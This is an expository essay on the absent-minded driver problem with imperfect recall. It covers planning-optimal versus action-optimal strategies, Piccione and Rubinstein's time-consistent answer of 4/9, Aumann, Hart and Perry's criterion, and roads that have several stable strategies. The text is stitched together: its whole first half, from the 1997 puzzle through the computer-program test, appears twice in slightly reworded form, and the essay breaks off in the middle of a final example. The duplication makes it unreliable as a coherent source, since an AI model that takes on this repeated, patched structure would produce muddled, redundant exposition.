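# Several action-optimal strategies in decision problems with imperfect recall, and whether the agent can choose among them

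## The absent-minded driver and the puzzle of 1997

Some decision problems have several stable strategies, meaning that an agent following one of them gains nothing by changing any single choice. If these strategies have different payoffs, can the agent choose the best one?

The question arises in decision problems with imperfect recall, a topic in game theory and decision theory, where a single agent acts several times and forgets some of what it once knew or did. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, who wants to leave a highway at the second exit but cannot tell, when he sees an exit, whether he has already passed one. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the driver in a 1997 article and saw a potential paradox in his situation. *Games and Economic Behavior* published the article with a set of replies. Nearly all the respondents disagreed with Piccione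 and Rubinstein, and several disagreed with each other.

### Trees, information sets and forgetting

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree. At each branching point, or node, either the agent chooses an action or chance determines what happens, and every path through the tree ends in a payoff. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella when it might rain faces a tree with four endings.

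An information set is a group of nodes that the agent cannot tell apart. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides et al., 2026) illustrates this with the buyer of a used car. The buyer cannot see whether the car is good or a lemon, so he has to make the same choice in both cases. He knows the whole tree and which information set he has reached. He does not know which node he is at, but he can form a belief about it.

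Unlike the buyer, who never had the information he lacks, an agent with imperfect recall had it and lost it. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) describes a small case in which chance picks left or right, and the player sees the result and makes a first choice. By her second choice, she remembers what she did but has forgotten what she saw. A player with perfect recall, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put it informally in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, could reconstruct from her present information set alone which sets she has visited and what she did at each.

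Absentmindedness is the special case of imperfect recall in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. A man standing at the medicine cabinet who cannot tell whether he has already stood there this morning is absentminded. The term comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), which allows for causes other than weak memory. A driver might remember every intersection he has passed perfectly and still fail to work out that the present one is the seventeenth. The agent could also be an organization in which many people with the same interests act at different moments, cannot talk to each other, and follow one set of instructions. Piccione and Rubinstein took this interpretation from a 1957 paper by the mathematician J. R. Isbell. In every case they ruled out external aids, so the driver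 cannot mark the dashboard at the first exit.

That leaves randomization, which matters more here than it does in most decision problems. A pure strategy fixes one action for each information set. There are two ways to bring chance into it:

- A mixed strategy draws once, before the start, among the pure strategies. The driver tosses a coin in the bar and then follows the result all night.
- A behavioural strategy attaches probabilities to the actions at each information set and draws afresh on every visit. The driver tosses a coin at each intersection.

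Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent as long as the players have perfect recall. With imperfect recall the equivalence fails, and *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to prefer behavioural strategies in that case: a player using a mixed strategy needs memory to carry the result of a single early draw from one information set to the next. In the literature on the driver, "strategy" nearly always means a behavioural strategy.

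Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell, that without absentmindedness some pure strategy does at least as well as any behavioural one, so the agent never needs to randomize. If every path visits an information set at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at that set, and the agent loses nothing by putting all the weight on the action with the largest coefficient. An absentminded agent may draw from the same probabilities twice on one path. The expected payoff then contains products of those probabilities, and its maximum can lie strictly between the pure actions.

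### The plan made in the bar

The driver sits in a bar, planning his way home. If he turns off at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second exit leads home and is worth 4. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. He knows that the two intersections will look alike to him and that at neither will he remember whether he has already been through one.

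If he has no way to randomize, he cannot get home. "Always exit" gives 0 and "always continue" gives 1, so he should plan on the motel. Tossing a coin once in the bar to choose between these plans does not help, because his average payoff would still be between 0 and 1. If he instead tosses a coin at every intersection, he gets home on a quarter of his trips and reaches the motel on another quarter, for an average payoff of 1.25.

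He can do slightly better with a biased coin. Let p be the probability of continuing at an intersection. He takes the first exit with probability 1−p, takes the second with probability p(1−p), and passes both with probability p². His expected payoff, assessed in the bar, is

0·(1−p) + 4p(1−p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is positive below p = 2/3 and negative above it. So the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Over nine typical trips, the driver would land in the disastrous area three times, get home twice and sleep in the motel four times.

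In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry call the moment in the bar the planning stage and the moment at an intersection the action stage. The puzzle is that the driver seems to reach different conclusions at the two stages.

### The puzzle on the road

In the version without a coin, the driver plans always to continue, which is worth 1. When he comes to an intersection, he gives each of the two a probability of one half, since his plan takes him through both. Turning off now would give him an even chance of 0 or 4, an expected payoff of 2, which is twice the value of his plan. So he would like to exit. But if he is a driver who exits, he would have turned off at the first intersection, so this must be the first, and he ought to continue. That returns him to his original plan, and the same reasoning again favors exiting.

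The driver wants to change his plan at the intersection without either of the usual reasons, a change in tastes or new information. He wants what he wanted in the bar, and he was already certain there that he would come to an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two reasonable principles. The first is that an agent who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless its information or preferences change. The second is that an agent should at every moment maximize its expected payoff, given its current beliefs.

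A biased coin softens the conflict without removing it. Let a be the driver's probability, at an intersection, that he is at the first one. If he is, the whole trip is still ahead of him. If he is at the second, only one choice remains. His expected payoff from continuing with probability p is therefore

a[4p(1−p) + p²] + (1−a)[4(1−p) + p].

For a fixed a, this is largest at p = (7a−3)/6a, or at p = 0 when that number is negative. It equals the planned 2/3 only if a = 1, meaning the driver is sure that he has not yet passed an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein found such a belief unreasonable. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Three out of five arrivals are therefore at the first, which suggests a = 3/5.

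With a = 3/5, the formula gives p = 1/3, half the probability he had planned. By his present calculation, switching to the new rule would raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8.

He cannot stop there, though, because the belief a = 3/5 assumed that he continues with probability 2/3, and he has now chosen 1/3. In general, counting arrivals gives a = 1/(1+p). (Piccione and Rubinstein also considered another way of forming the belief, had no firm view about which was right, and noted that the puzzle remains under both.) For p = 1/3 the belief is a = 3/4, and the best response to it is p = 1/2. For p = 1/2 the belief is a = 2/3, and the best response is p = 5/12. Repeating this gives values of p that alternately rise and fall by smaller steps and converge to a single value. Substituting a = 1/(1+p) into the formula gives an equation for that value, p = (4−3p)/6, whose only solution is p =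 4/9.

So 4/9 is the only strategy that the driver, reasoning in this way, has no wish to revise. Piccione and Rubinstein state it as exiting with probability 5/9 and call it the only time-consistent strategy. Assessed in the bar, its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 1.33 he could have had by sticking to his plan. The optimal strategy in their example is therefore not time consistent.

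### What the answer 4/9 takes for granted

This calculation depends on the assumption that the driver's present decision fixes p at every later intersection. In the first bracket of the road formula, the same p stands for his choice now and his choice at the next intersection, if there is one. Piccione and Rubinstein's definition of time consistency presumes that the agent can commit itself to a future course of action, and they remark that this would be naive in an agent who knows that it may revise the plan again later. Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that the driver has this power. Their own criterion, action-optimality, lets him change only his present choice and holds his choice at the other intersection fixed. By that criterion, the plan of 2/3 is stable and there is no paradox.

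The calculation also keeps a fixed while the driver compares one p with another. He treats his belief about where he is as settled, picks the best p for it, and only afterwards asks whether the two fit together. One could instead let a change with every p he considers. A driver inclined to continue is more often at the second intersection than a driver inclined to exit, so, on this way of thinking, his own inclination is evidence about where he is. Putting a = 1/(1+p) into the payoff before maximizing gives

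(8p − 6p²)/(1+p),

which is largest at p = √(7/3) − 1, about 0.53. This is a different answer to a different question, and it is easy to confuse with 4/9 because both use the same formula for the belief. The driver who arrives at 4/9 takes what he did at any earlier intersection as given and controls everything from now on. The driver who arrives at 0.53 evaluates each p as if he had been following it all along.

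| How the driver compares values of p | His answer | Planning payoff |
|---|---|---|
| In the bar, before any intersection | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| On the road, with p governing this choice and later ones, and a fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| On the road, with p governing every choice, and a changing with it | about 0.53 | 1.28 |

The first row must have the highest value in the last column, because the plan made in the bar is by construction the one with the highest average payoff per trip. A driver who acts on either of the other two calculations will therefore get a lower total payoff over many trips, though that alone doesn't prove those calculations mistaken.

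In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their answer to the replies, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) restated the conflict as a test for a computer program. Suppose that a program calculates the rational strategy for problems like the driver's, and that he runs it at each intersection. He can then type Y to carry out its result, or type N to erase the program and install another that continues with some stated probability at this intersection and any later one. If the first program really computes what is rational, it seems that he should type Y whatever the stated probability is. But suppose the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and the replacement continues with probability 1/3. If the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, the expected payoffs are, as above, 1.8 for N and 1.6 for Y. The only recommendation that passes the test for every possible replacement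 is to exit with probability 5/9. They added that it is easy to design another test that this recommendation fails.

I would not read this as a defence of 4/9, and they did not offer it as one.

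## The absent-minded driver and the puzzle of 1997

In some decision problems, several strategies are stable, meaning that an agent following one of them gains nothing by changing any single choice. If these strategies have different payoffs, can the agent choose the best one?

The question arises in decision problems with imperfect recall, a topic in game theory and decision theory. In these problems, a single agent acts several times and forgets some of what it once knew or did. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, who wants to leave a highway at the second exit but cannot tell, when he sees an exit, whether he has already passed one. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the driver in a 1997 article and thought his situation might amount to a paradox. The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published the article with a set of replies, which proposed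 several ways to resolve the puzzle.

### Trees, information sets and forgetting

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree. At each branching point, or node, either the agent chooses an action or a chance event occurs, and every path through the tree ends in a payoff. For example, the tree for deciding whether to take an umbrella when it might rain has four endings.

An information set is a group of nodes that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides et al., 2026) illustrates the idea with a used-car buyer who cannot see whether the car is good or a lemon, and so has to make the same choice in both cases. He knows the whole tree and which information set he has reached. He does not know which node in the set he is at, but he can form a belief about it.

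Unlike the buyer, who never had the information he lacks, an agent with imperfect recall had information and lost it. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) describes a small case in which chance picks left or right and the player sees the result before making her first choice. By her second choice, she remembers what she did but has forgotten what she saw. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player with perfect recall could reconstruct from her present information set alone which sets she has visited and what she did at each.

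Absentmindedness is the special case of imperfect recall in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. For example, a man at the medicine cabinet is absentminded if he cannot tell whether he has already stood there this morning. The term comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). They thought it could describe more than weak memory. A driver might have a perfect mental picture of every intersection and still fail to work out that he is at the seventeenth. The agent might also be an organization, an interpretation they took from a 1957 paper by the mathematician John Isbell. In such an organization, many people with the same interests act at different moments, have trouble communicating, and follow one set of instructions. Under every interpretation, Piccione and Rubinstein ruled out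 external aids, so the driver cannot mark the dashboard at the first exit.

That leaves randomization, which matters more here than in most decision problems. A pure strategy fixes one action for each information set. There are two ways to bring chance into it:

- A mixed strategy draws once, before the start, among the pure strategies. The driver tosses a coin in the bar and then follows the result all night.
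- A behavioural strategy attaches probabilities to the actions at each information set and draws afresh on every visit. The driver tosses a coin at each intersection.

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent as long as the players have perfect recall. With imperfect recall the equivalence fails, and *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to prefer behavioural strategies in that case: an agent needs memory to carry the result of a single early draw from one information set to the next. In the literature on the driver, "strategy" nearly always means a behavioural strategy.

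Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell, that an agent without absentmindedness never needs to randomize, because some pure strategy does at least as well as any behavioural one. If every path visits an information set at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at that set, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the action with the largest coefficient. An absentminded agent may visit the same information set twice on one path. The expected payoff then contains products of the probabilities at that set, so it can be nonlinear, and its maximum can lie strictly between the pure actions.

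### The plan made in the bar

The driver sits in a bar late at night, planning his way home. If he turns off at the first exit, he reaches a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second exit leads home and is worth 4. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. He knows that the two intersections will look alike to him and that at neither will he remember whether he has already been through one.

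If he has no way to randomize, he cannot get home. "Always exit" gives 0 and "always continue" gives 1, so he should plan to continue to the motel. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between these plans does not help, because it only mixes a payoff of 0 with a payoff of 1. If he instead tosses a coin at every intersection, he gets home on a quarter of his trips and ends up at the motel on another quarter, for an average payoff of 1.25.

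He can do slightly better with a biased coin. Let p be the probability of continuing at an intersection. He takes the first exit with probability 1−p, takes the second with probability p(1−p), and passes both with probability p². His expected payoff, assessed in the bar, is

0·(1−p) + 4p(1−p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is positive below p = 2/3 and negative above it. So the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3. Over nine trips, the driver would on average reach the disastrous area three times, home twice and the motel four times.

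In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) call the moment in the bar the planning stage and the moment at an intersection the action stage. The puzzle is that the driver seems to reach different conclusions at the two stages.

### The puzzle on the road

In the version without a coin, the driver has planned always to continue, which is worth 1. When he comes to an intersection, he gives each of the two a probability of one half, since his plan takes him through both. Exiting now would give him 0 or 4 with equal probability, an expected payoff of 2, which is twice what the plan is worth. So he would like to exit. But if he then reasons that he is the sort of driver who exits, he would have turned off at the first intersection, so this must be the first. In that case he ought to continue, which brings him back to his original plan and the same reason for exiting.

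People usually change their plans because their preferences have changed or they have learned something. The driver's preferences are the same as they were in the bar, and he learns nothing by reaching an intersection, because he was already certain he would come to one. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two reasonable principles. One is that an agent who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless its information or preferences change. The other is that an agent should always maximize its expected payoff given its current beliefs.

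A biased coin does not remove the conflict. Let a be the driver's probability, at an intersection, that he is at the first one. If he is, the whole trip is still ahead of him. If he is at the second, only one choice remains. His expected payoff from continuing with probability p is therefore

a[4p(1−p) + p²] + (1−a)[4(1−p) + p].

For a fixed a, this is largest at p = (7a−3)/(6a), or at p = 0 when that number is negative. It agrees with the plan of 2/3 only if a = 1, meaning the driver is sure that he has not yet passed an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein found such a belief unreasonable. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Three out of five arrivals are therefore at the first, which suggests a = 3/5.

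With a = 3/5, the formula gives p = 1/3, half the probability he had planned. He now calculates an expected payoff of 1.8 from the new rule and 1.6 from the old one, so switching seems better to him.

The belief a = 3/5 assumed a driver who continues with probability 2/3, but he has now decided to continue with probability 1/3, so he has to revise the belief. In general, counting arrivals gives a = 1/(1+p). (Piccione and Rubinstein also considered another way of forming the belief, and noted that the puzzle remains under both.) For p = 1/3 the belief should be a = 3/4, and the best response to it is p = 1/2. For p = 1/2 the belief is 2/3, and the best response is 5/12. Repeating this moves p up and down by smaller and smaller steps toward a single value. Substituting a = 1/(1+p) into the formula for the best p gives p = (4−3p)/6, and its only solution, p = 4/9, is that value.

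Continuing with probability 4/9 is therefore the only strategy that a driver who reasons this way would not want to revise. Piccione and Rubinstein state it as exiting with probability 5/9 and call it the only time-consistent strategy. Its expected payoff, assessed in the bar, is just 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with the 1.33 he could have had by sticking to his plan.

### What the answer 4/9 takes for granted

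This calculation assumes that the driver's present choice also fixes his choice at the next intersection, since the same p stands for both in the first bracket of the road formula. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that their definition of time consistency presumes that the agent can commit itself to a future course of action, and they remark that this expectation is naive in an agent who knows that it may revise the plan again. Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that the driver can commit himself in this way. Their own criterion, action-optimality, lets him change only his present choice and holds the other one fixed. By that criterion, the plan of 2/3 is stable and there is no paradox.

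The calculation also keeps a fixed while the driver compares one p with another. He treats his belief about where he is as settled, picks the best p for it, and only afterwards asks whether the two fit together. One could instead let a change with every p he considers. A driver inclined to continue is more often at the second intersection than a driver inclined to exit, so, on this way of thinking, his own inclination is evidence about where he is. Putting a = 1/(1+p) into the payoff before maximizing gives

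(8p − 6p²)/(1+p),

which is largest at p = √(7/3) − 1, about 0.53. It is easy to confuse this with the previous answer, because both use the same formula for the belief. The driver who arrives at 4/9 takes what he did at any earlier intersection as given and controls everything from now on. The driver who arrives at 0.53 evaluates each p as if he had been following it all along.

| How the driver compares values of p | His answer | Planning payoff |
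|---|---|---|
| In the bar, before any intersection | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| On the road, with p governing this choice and later ones, and a fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| On the road, with p governing every choice, and a changing with it | about 0.53 | 1.28 |

The first row must have the highest value in the last column, because the plan made in the bar is by construction the one with the highest average payoff per trip. A driver who acts on either of the other two calculations will therefore get a lower total payoff over many trips, though that alone doesn't prove those calculations mistaken.

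*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), which answers the replies, restates the conflict as a test for a computer program. At each intersection, the driver runs a program that calculates the rational strategy for problems like his. He can then type Y to carry out the result, or N to replace the program with one that continues with a stated probability at this intersection and any later one. If the first program computes what is rational, it seems that he should type Y whatever the stated probability is. But suppose the result is to continue with probability 2/3, and the replacement would continue with probability 1/3. If the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, N has the higher expected payoff, 1.8 against 1.6 for Y, as calculated above. The only result that passes this test for every possible replacement is to exit with probability 5/9.

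They meant this as a point about the model, not a defence of 4/9, and they added that one can easily design another test that 4/9 would fail. A tree with information sets doesn't specify whether the agent plans before the start, whether it can change its strategy on the way (and then change it again), or how far ahead a choice made now applies. These details don't matter with perfect recall, because the best plan remains the best at every later step, but in the driver's case the answer depends on them. Piccione and Rubinstein had called commitment to the plan made in the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they said in both papers that they had no settled view of how to resolve the paradox.

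### One agent in the position of several players

If the driver cannot control what he does at the other intersection, he is much like a player who cannot control what another player does. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) say that ideas of equilibrium arise in problems with only one agent because a forgetful agent finds it harder to coordinate its present action with those it takes at other times.

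A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, Alexis prefers Bach and Beverley prefers Stravinsky, but both get nothing if they go to different concerts. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies, one at each concert, and a third in which both players randomize.

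A single forgetful agent can face the same structure, without the conflicting preferences. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the agent first chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses l or r. The best strategy is R followed by r. Suppose, for illustration, that it is worth 2, L followed by l is worth 1, and the other combinations are worth nothing. An agent who expects to play l later does best to play L now, since R would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. An agent who believes it has played L does best to play l. L followed by l is therefore as stable as the best strategy, even though the same agent makes both choices and would have picked R and r if asked before the start.

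## Action-optimal strategies and how a problem comes to have several

The agent that plays L and then l is stuck with the worse outcome because reaching the better one takes two changes, and it can make only one at a time. The driver can get stuck in the same way, but his case is harder to check. The agent with the letters can tell its two choices apart, so it can hold one fixed and consider changing the other. The driver's intersections look the same to him, so he knows that whatever he concludes at one, he will also conclude at the other.

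### The definition

Aumann and colleagues dealt with this by making two observations. The first is that when the driver is at an intersection, he determines only what he does there, not what he does at the other one. The second is that any reasoning that holds at one intersection also holds at the other, and the driver knows this.

The first observation means that the driver treats his probability of continuing at the other intersections as a given number, q, and the second means that his answer at the present intersection has to be q as well. So a strategy of continuing with probability q is action-optimal if a driver who assumes he will follow it at every other intersection can do no better than to follow it at this one.

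For a road with three intersections, one can check a strategy as follows:

1. Suppose that the driver continues with probability q at every other intersection.
2. Work out how likely he is to be at each intersection. He reaches the first on every trip, the second on a fraction q of his trips and the third on a fraction q², so the weights are 1 : q : q².
3. For each intersection, work out how much he would gain by continuing there instead of exiting, if he continues with probability q at any intersection that follows. The gain may be negative.
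4. Multiply each gain by its weight and add up the results.

If the total is positive, the driver should continue for certain, and if it is negative, he should exit for certain. If it is zero, continuing and exiting are equally good, and so is any way of randomizing between them. A value of q strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore action-optimal only when the total is zero. "Always exit" (q = 0) is action-optimal when the total is zero or negative, and "always continue" (q = 1) when it is zero or positive. (Dividing the total by the sum of the weights would give the driver's expected gain, but this doesn't affect the sign.)

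On the original road, the exits pay 0 and 4 and driving past both pays 1. At the second intersection, continuing costs the driver 3, since he gets the motel instead of home. At the first, exiting gives him 0. Continuing takes him to the second intersection, where he can expect 4(1−q) + q, so he gains 4 − 3q. The weighted total is

(4 − 3q) + q(−3) = 4 − 6q,

which is zero only at q = 2/3, the plan he made in the bar. A driver following this plan gives the first intersection a probability of 3/5. By his calculation, exiting now and continuing now are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

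The answer of 4/9, which comes from assuming that the present choice also determines the later one, fails this test. At q = 4/9 the total is 4/3, so a driver who controlled only his present choice would continue for certain.

If the driver has no way to randomize, this road has no action-optimal strategy, because whichever pure strategy he adopts, he has a reason to do the opposite. Aumann and colleagues thought the version without a coin was not particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein thought the paradox was strongest there and saw no reason why a rational agent must always have a randomizing device.

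### Where the weights come from

The weights in step 2 come from counting arrivals, as in the calculation that led to 4/9. Beliefs formed this way are called frequency beliefs. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) also support them with a bet in *The Forgetful Passenger*. In their example, a passenger has no control over a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each of two identical intersections. Counting arrivals gives the first intersection a probability of 2/3.

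At every intersection, the passenger can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end of the road. If he buys one every time, he breaks even on average at a price of $33⅓. A price that is fair over all his trips should also seem fair to him at an intersection. The car reaches the end with probability 1/4 from the first intersection and 1/2 from the second, so $33⅓ seems fair to him only if he assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection.

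Different weights would change which strategies pass the test. If the driver on the original road planned to continue with probability 2/3 but considered the two intersections equally likely, he would value exiting at 2 and continuing at 1.5, so he would abandon the best plan available to him.

### Why both observations matter

Without the second observation, a strategy that the driver cannot carry out could pass the test. Itzhak Gilboa's reply to Piccione and Rubinstein models the driver as two agents who are equally likely to act first and who each take the other's behaviour as given. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, this game has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time, the one who continues comes first and the other then takes the exit for home. The average payoff is 2, compared with 4/3 from the driver's best plan. But a single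 driver cannot use this strategy, because he would have to behave differently at two places that look the same to him. The only symmetric equilibrium, in which both agents use the same probability, is the driver's best plan of continuing with probability 2/3.

The first observation is more controversial. Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same approach under the name "modified multiselves", because it treats the agent as a series of selves who each control a single action. They granted that Aumann and colleagues' assumptions were possible and even plausible, but not that they were the only way to understand the problem. By their account, Aumann and colleagues thought that the driver could control a later intersection only by wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that the alternative is mysterious too, because the driver will face identical circumstances later and it is unclear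 why he should believe that a change he makes now is a single event and no evidence about what he will do then.

### A road with three exits

With the original payoffs, only one strategy is action-optimal. Aumann and colleagues also gave an example with several, in which the highway has three intersections that look alike. The first exit pays 7, the second 0 and the third 22, and driving past all three pays 2. In *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dadadarren (2021) uses this example to argue against Aumann and colleagues.

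Assessed before the start, continuing with probability p at every intersection is worth

f(p) = 7(1−p) + 0·p(1−p) + 22p²(1−p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

The best plan is to always exit, which pays 7. The third exit pays much more, but to take it the driver must continue twice and then turn off. If he continues with the same probability at every intersection, his chance of doing this is at most 4/27, or about 15%.

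To find the action-optimal strategies, suppose again that he continues with probability q everywhere else.

| Intersection | Weight | Exit now | Continue now | Gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 22q − 20q² | −7 + 22q − 20q² |
| Second | q | 0 | 22 − 20q | 22 − 20q |
| Third | q² | 22 | 2 | −20 |

Multiplying the gains by the weights and adding them gives

(−7 + 22q − 20q²) + q(22 − 20q) + q²(−20) = −7 + 44q − 60q².

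This total is zero at q = 7/30 and at q = 1/2. It is positive between these two values and negative on either side of them. At q = 0 it is −7, so a driver who always exits does best to exit now, and "always exit" is action-optimal too. At q = 1 it is −23, so a driver who always continues would rather exit, and "always continue" is not action-optimal. That leaves three action-optimal strategies:

| Probability of continuing | Planning payoff | Intersection payoff, with frequency beliefs |
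|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7/30 | about 6.31 | about 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 50/7, or about 7.14 |

The planning payoff is the average payoff per trip. The intersection payoff is what a driver following the strategy expects when he is at an intersection and doesn't know which one. "Always exit" has the highest planning payoff, but 1/2 has the highest intersection payoff of the three, because the intersection payoff is averaged over arrivals at intersections and so counts a long trip several times.

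The case of q = 1/2 is easy to check by hand. Over eight typical trips, a driver who tosses a fair coin at every intersection arrives at the first eight times, at the second four times and at the third twice. He therefore gives them probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If he exits now, he expects

(4/7)·7 + (2/7)·0 + (1/7)·22 = 50/7.

If he continues now and goes back to tossing his coin at any later intersection, he expects 6 from the first intersection, 12 from the second and 2 from the third, for

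(4/7)·6 + (2/7)·12 + (1/7)·2 = 50/7.

The two actions are equally good, so he may as well toss the coin.

A driver who always exits, by contrast, strictly prefers exiting to continuing. He is certain that he is at the first intersection, where exiting gives him 7. If he continued just this once, he would exit at the second intersection as usual and get 0.

It is strange to call the strategy of 7/30 stable, because it is a local minimum of the planning payoff. It is worth about 6.31 per trip, while continuing with probability 0.2 is worth 6.32 and continuing with probability 0.3 is worth 6.34. It is action-optimal only because the driver may change just one choice at a time, and no single change affects his expected payoff. If he continued slightly more often than 7/30 everywhere else, he would do best to continue for certain here, and if he continued slightly less often, he would do best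 to exit. A driver who adjusted his habits gradually would therefore drift away from 7/30. At 1/2, by contrast, small departures give him a reason to come back.

Finding an action-optimal strategy is a different calculation from maximizing the intersection payoff. In a discussion under the post, a commenter claimed that 1/2 maximizes this payoff, but it peaks slightly lower, near 0.495. dadadarren accepted the claim but correctly replied that Aumann and colleagues' method finds stable points and that a match would be a coincidence. The difference is clearer on the original road, where the intersection payoff is highest at about 0.53 and the action-optimal strategy is 2/3.

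### Why the best plan always passes the test

The total, −7 + 44q − 60q², is also the slope of f at q. The same is true on the original road, where the total is 4 − 6q and the planning payoff, 4p − 3p², has slope 4 − 6p.

To see why, imagine that the driver could set a separate probability of continuing at each of the three intersections. Slightly raising the one at the second intersection would matter only on trips that reach that intersection, so his planning payoff would change at a rate equal to his chance of reaching it times his gain from continuing there. The same holds for the other two intersections. Because he actually has only one probability, raising it raises all three together, and the three rates add up. The slope of the planning payoff is therefore the sum of these rates, which is the total in step 4.

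It follows that every planning-optimal strategy is action-optimal. Suppose the best plan is to continue with some probability p strictly between 0 and 1. The slope at p must be zero, since otherwise the driver could improve the plan by moving p slightly up or down. The total is then also zero, so the plan is action-optimal. If the best plan is always to exit, the slope at p = 0 cannot be positive, and if it is always to continue, the slope at p = 1 cannot be negative. The plan is therefore action-optimal in both of these cases too.

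Piccione and Rubinstein also obtained this result, and Aumann and colleagues call it "a general phenomenon". In a problem with several information sets, the same argument applies to each one, with the agent's behaviour at the others held fixed. An agent carrying out the best plan therefore never finds that it could do better by changing only its present action.

The converse fails because the slope can be zero where the payoff isn't at its highest. On the road with three exits, the planning payoff starts at 7 for p = 0, falls to 6.31 at p = 7/30, climbs to 6.5 at p = 1/2 and then falls to 2 at p = 1. A planner can compare all the strategies and pick the best, but a driver who checks whether to change a single choice learns only the slope at his current strategy. At the bottom of the dip (p = 7/30) and at the lower peak (p = 1/2), the slope is zero and gives him no reason to change, even though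 a better strategy exists. This doesn't happen to the original driver, because his planning payoff has just one peak.

Pierpaolo Battigalli's reply uses a somewhat more demanding test. As Piccione and Rubinstein summarize it, an agent who reconsiders its plan may change its present action and also what it would do at any information set that the original plan could never have led to. Battigalli reasons that an agent cannot send new instructions to a later self who will have no way of noticing that anything has changed. He proved that every optimal strategy passes this test and that every strategy that passes is action-optimal, but a strategy can pass without being optimal. The additional freedom does not help the driver, because his road has only one information set and he is sure to reach it. All three strategies on the road with three exits therefore pass Battigalli's test as well.

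Joseph Halpern's reply includes a test that excludes the inferior strategies. The driver reviews his entire strategy, believing he is at the first intersection. His calculation is then the same as in the bar, so with three exits only "always exit" passes. Piccione and Rubinstein found the driver's belief hard to make sense of. A driver who is content with his plan has no reason to rule out the second intersection. A driver who wants to change his plan could arguably infer that this is his first opportunity, since he would already have changed it at an earlier one, but then the content driver should also draw conclusions from being content.

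Battigalli, Halpern, Gilboa, and Aumann and his colleagues all arrive at 2/3 on the original road. They agree partly because of its particular payoffs, and they would not all agree about a road with several stable strategies.

### When the information sets do not form a partition

The argument from the slope assumes that every decision point belongs to exactly one information set, or in game theorists' terms, that the information sets partition the decision points. So if the driver thinks at the first intersection that he might be at the second, then at the second he must think that he might be at the first. Board (2003), in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, considered variants of the driver's problem without this assumption, including one in which a planning-optimal strategy is not action-optimal. Board also showed that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

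The following example, which is not Board's, shows how the theorem can fail. A driver is on a road with two exits. The first pays 2, the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. A tall sign stands at the second exit, so the driver always recognizes it when he is there. At the first exit he sees no sign, but he doesn't infer anything from its absence and still believes he might be at either exit.

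His best plan is to continue when he is unsure and to exit when he sees the sign, which earns him 4 on every trip. With this plan he passes through each intersection once per trip, so at the first intersection he assigns probability one half to being at each. Exiting now would get him 2 or 4, an average of 3, while continuing would get him 4 or 1, an average of 2.5. He therefore exits, so his best plan is not action-optimal.

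His mistake is to count the loss from continuing at the second intersection. He is never unsure there, so the choice he makes when unsure never takes effect there. The planning payoff rises by 2 for each unit of probability he adds to continuing when unsure, but his own total is 2 − 3 = −1. Because the total no longer equals the slope of the planning payoff, the best plan is not guaranteed to pass the test. If he applied the test consistently, he would settle on continuing with probability 2/3 when unsure, which is worth only 10/3.

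### A smaller example

Two exits are enough for a problem to have several action-optimal strategies, as another invented road shows. The first exit pays 1, the second pays 0, and driving past both pays 2. The planning payoff is

(1−p) + 0·p(1−p) + 2p² = 1 − p + 2p².

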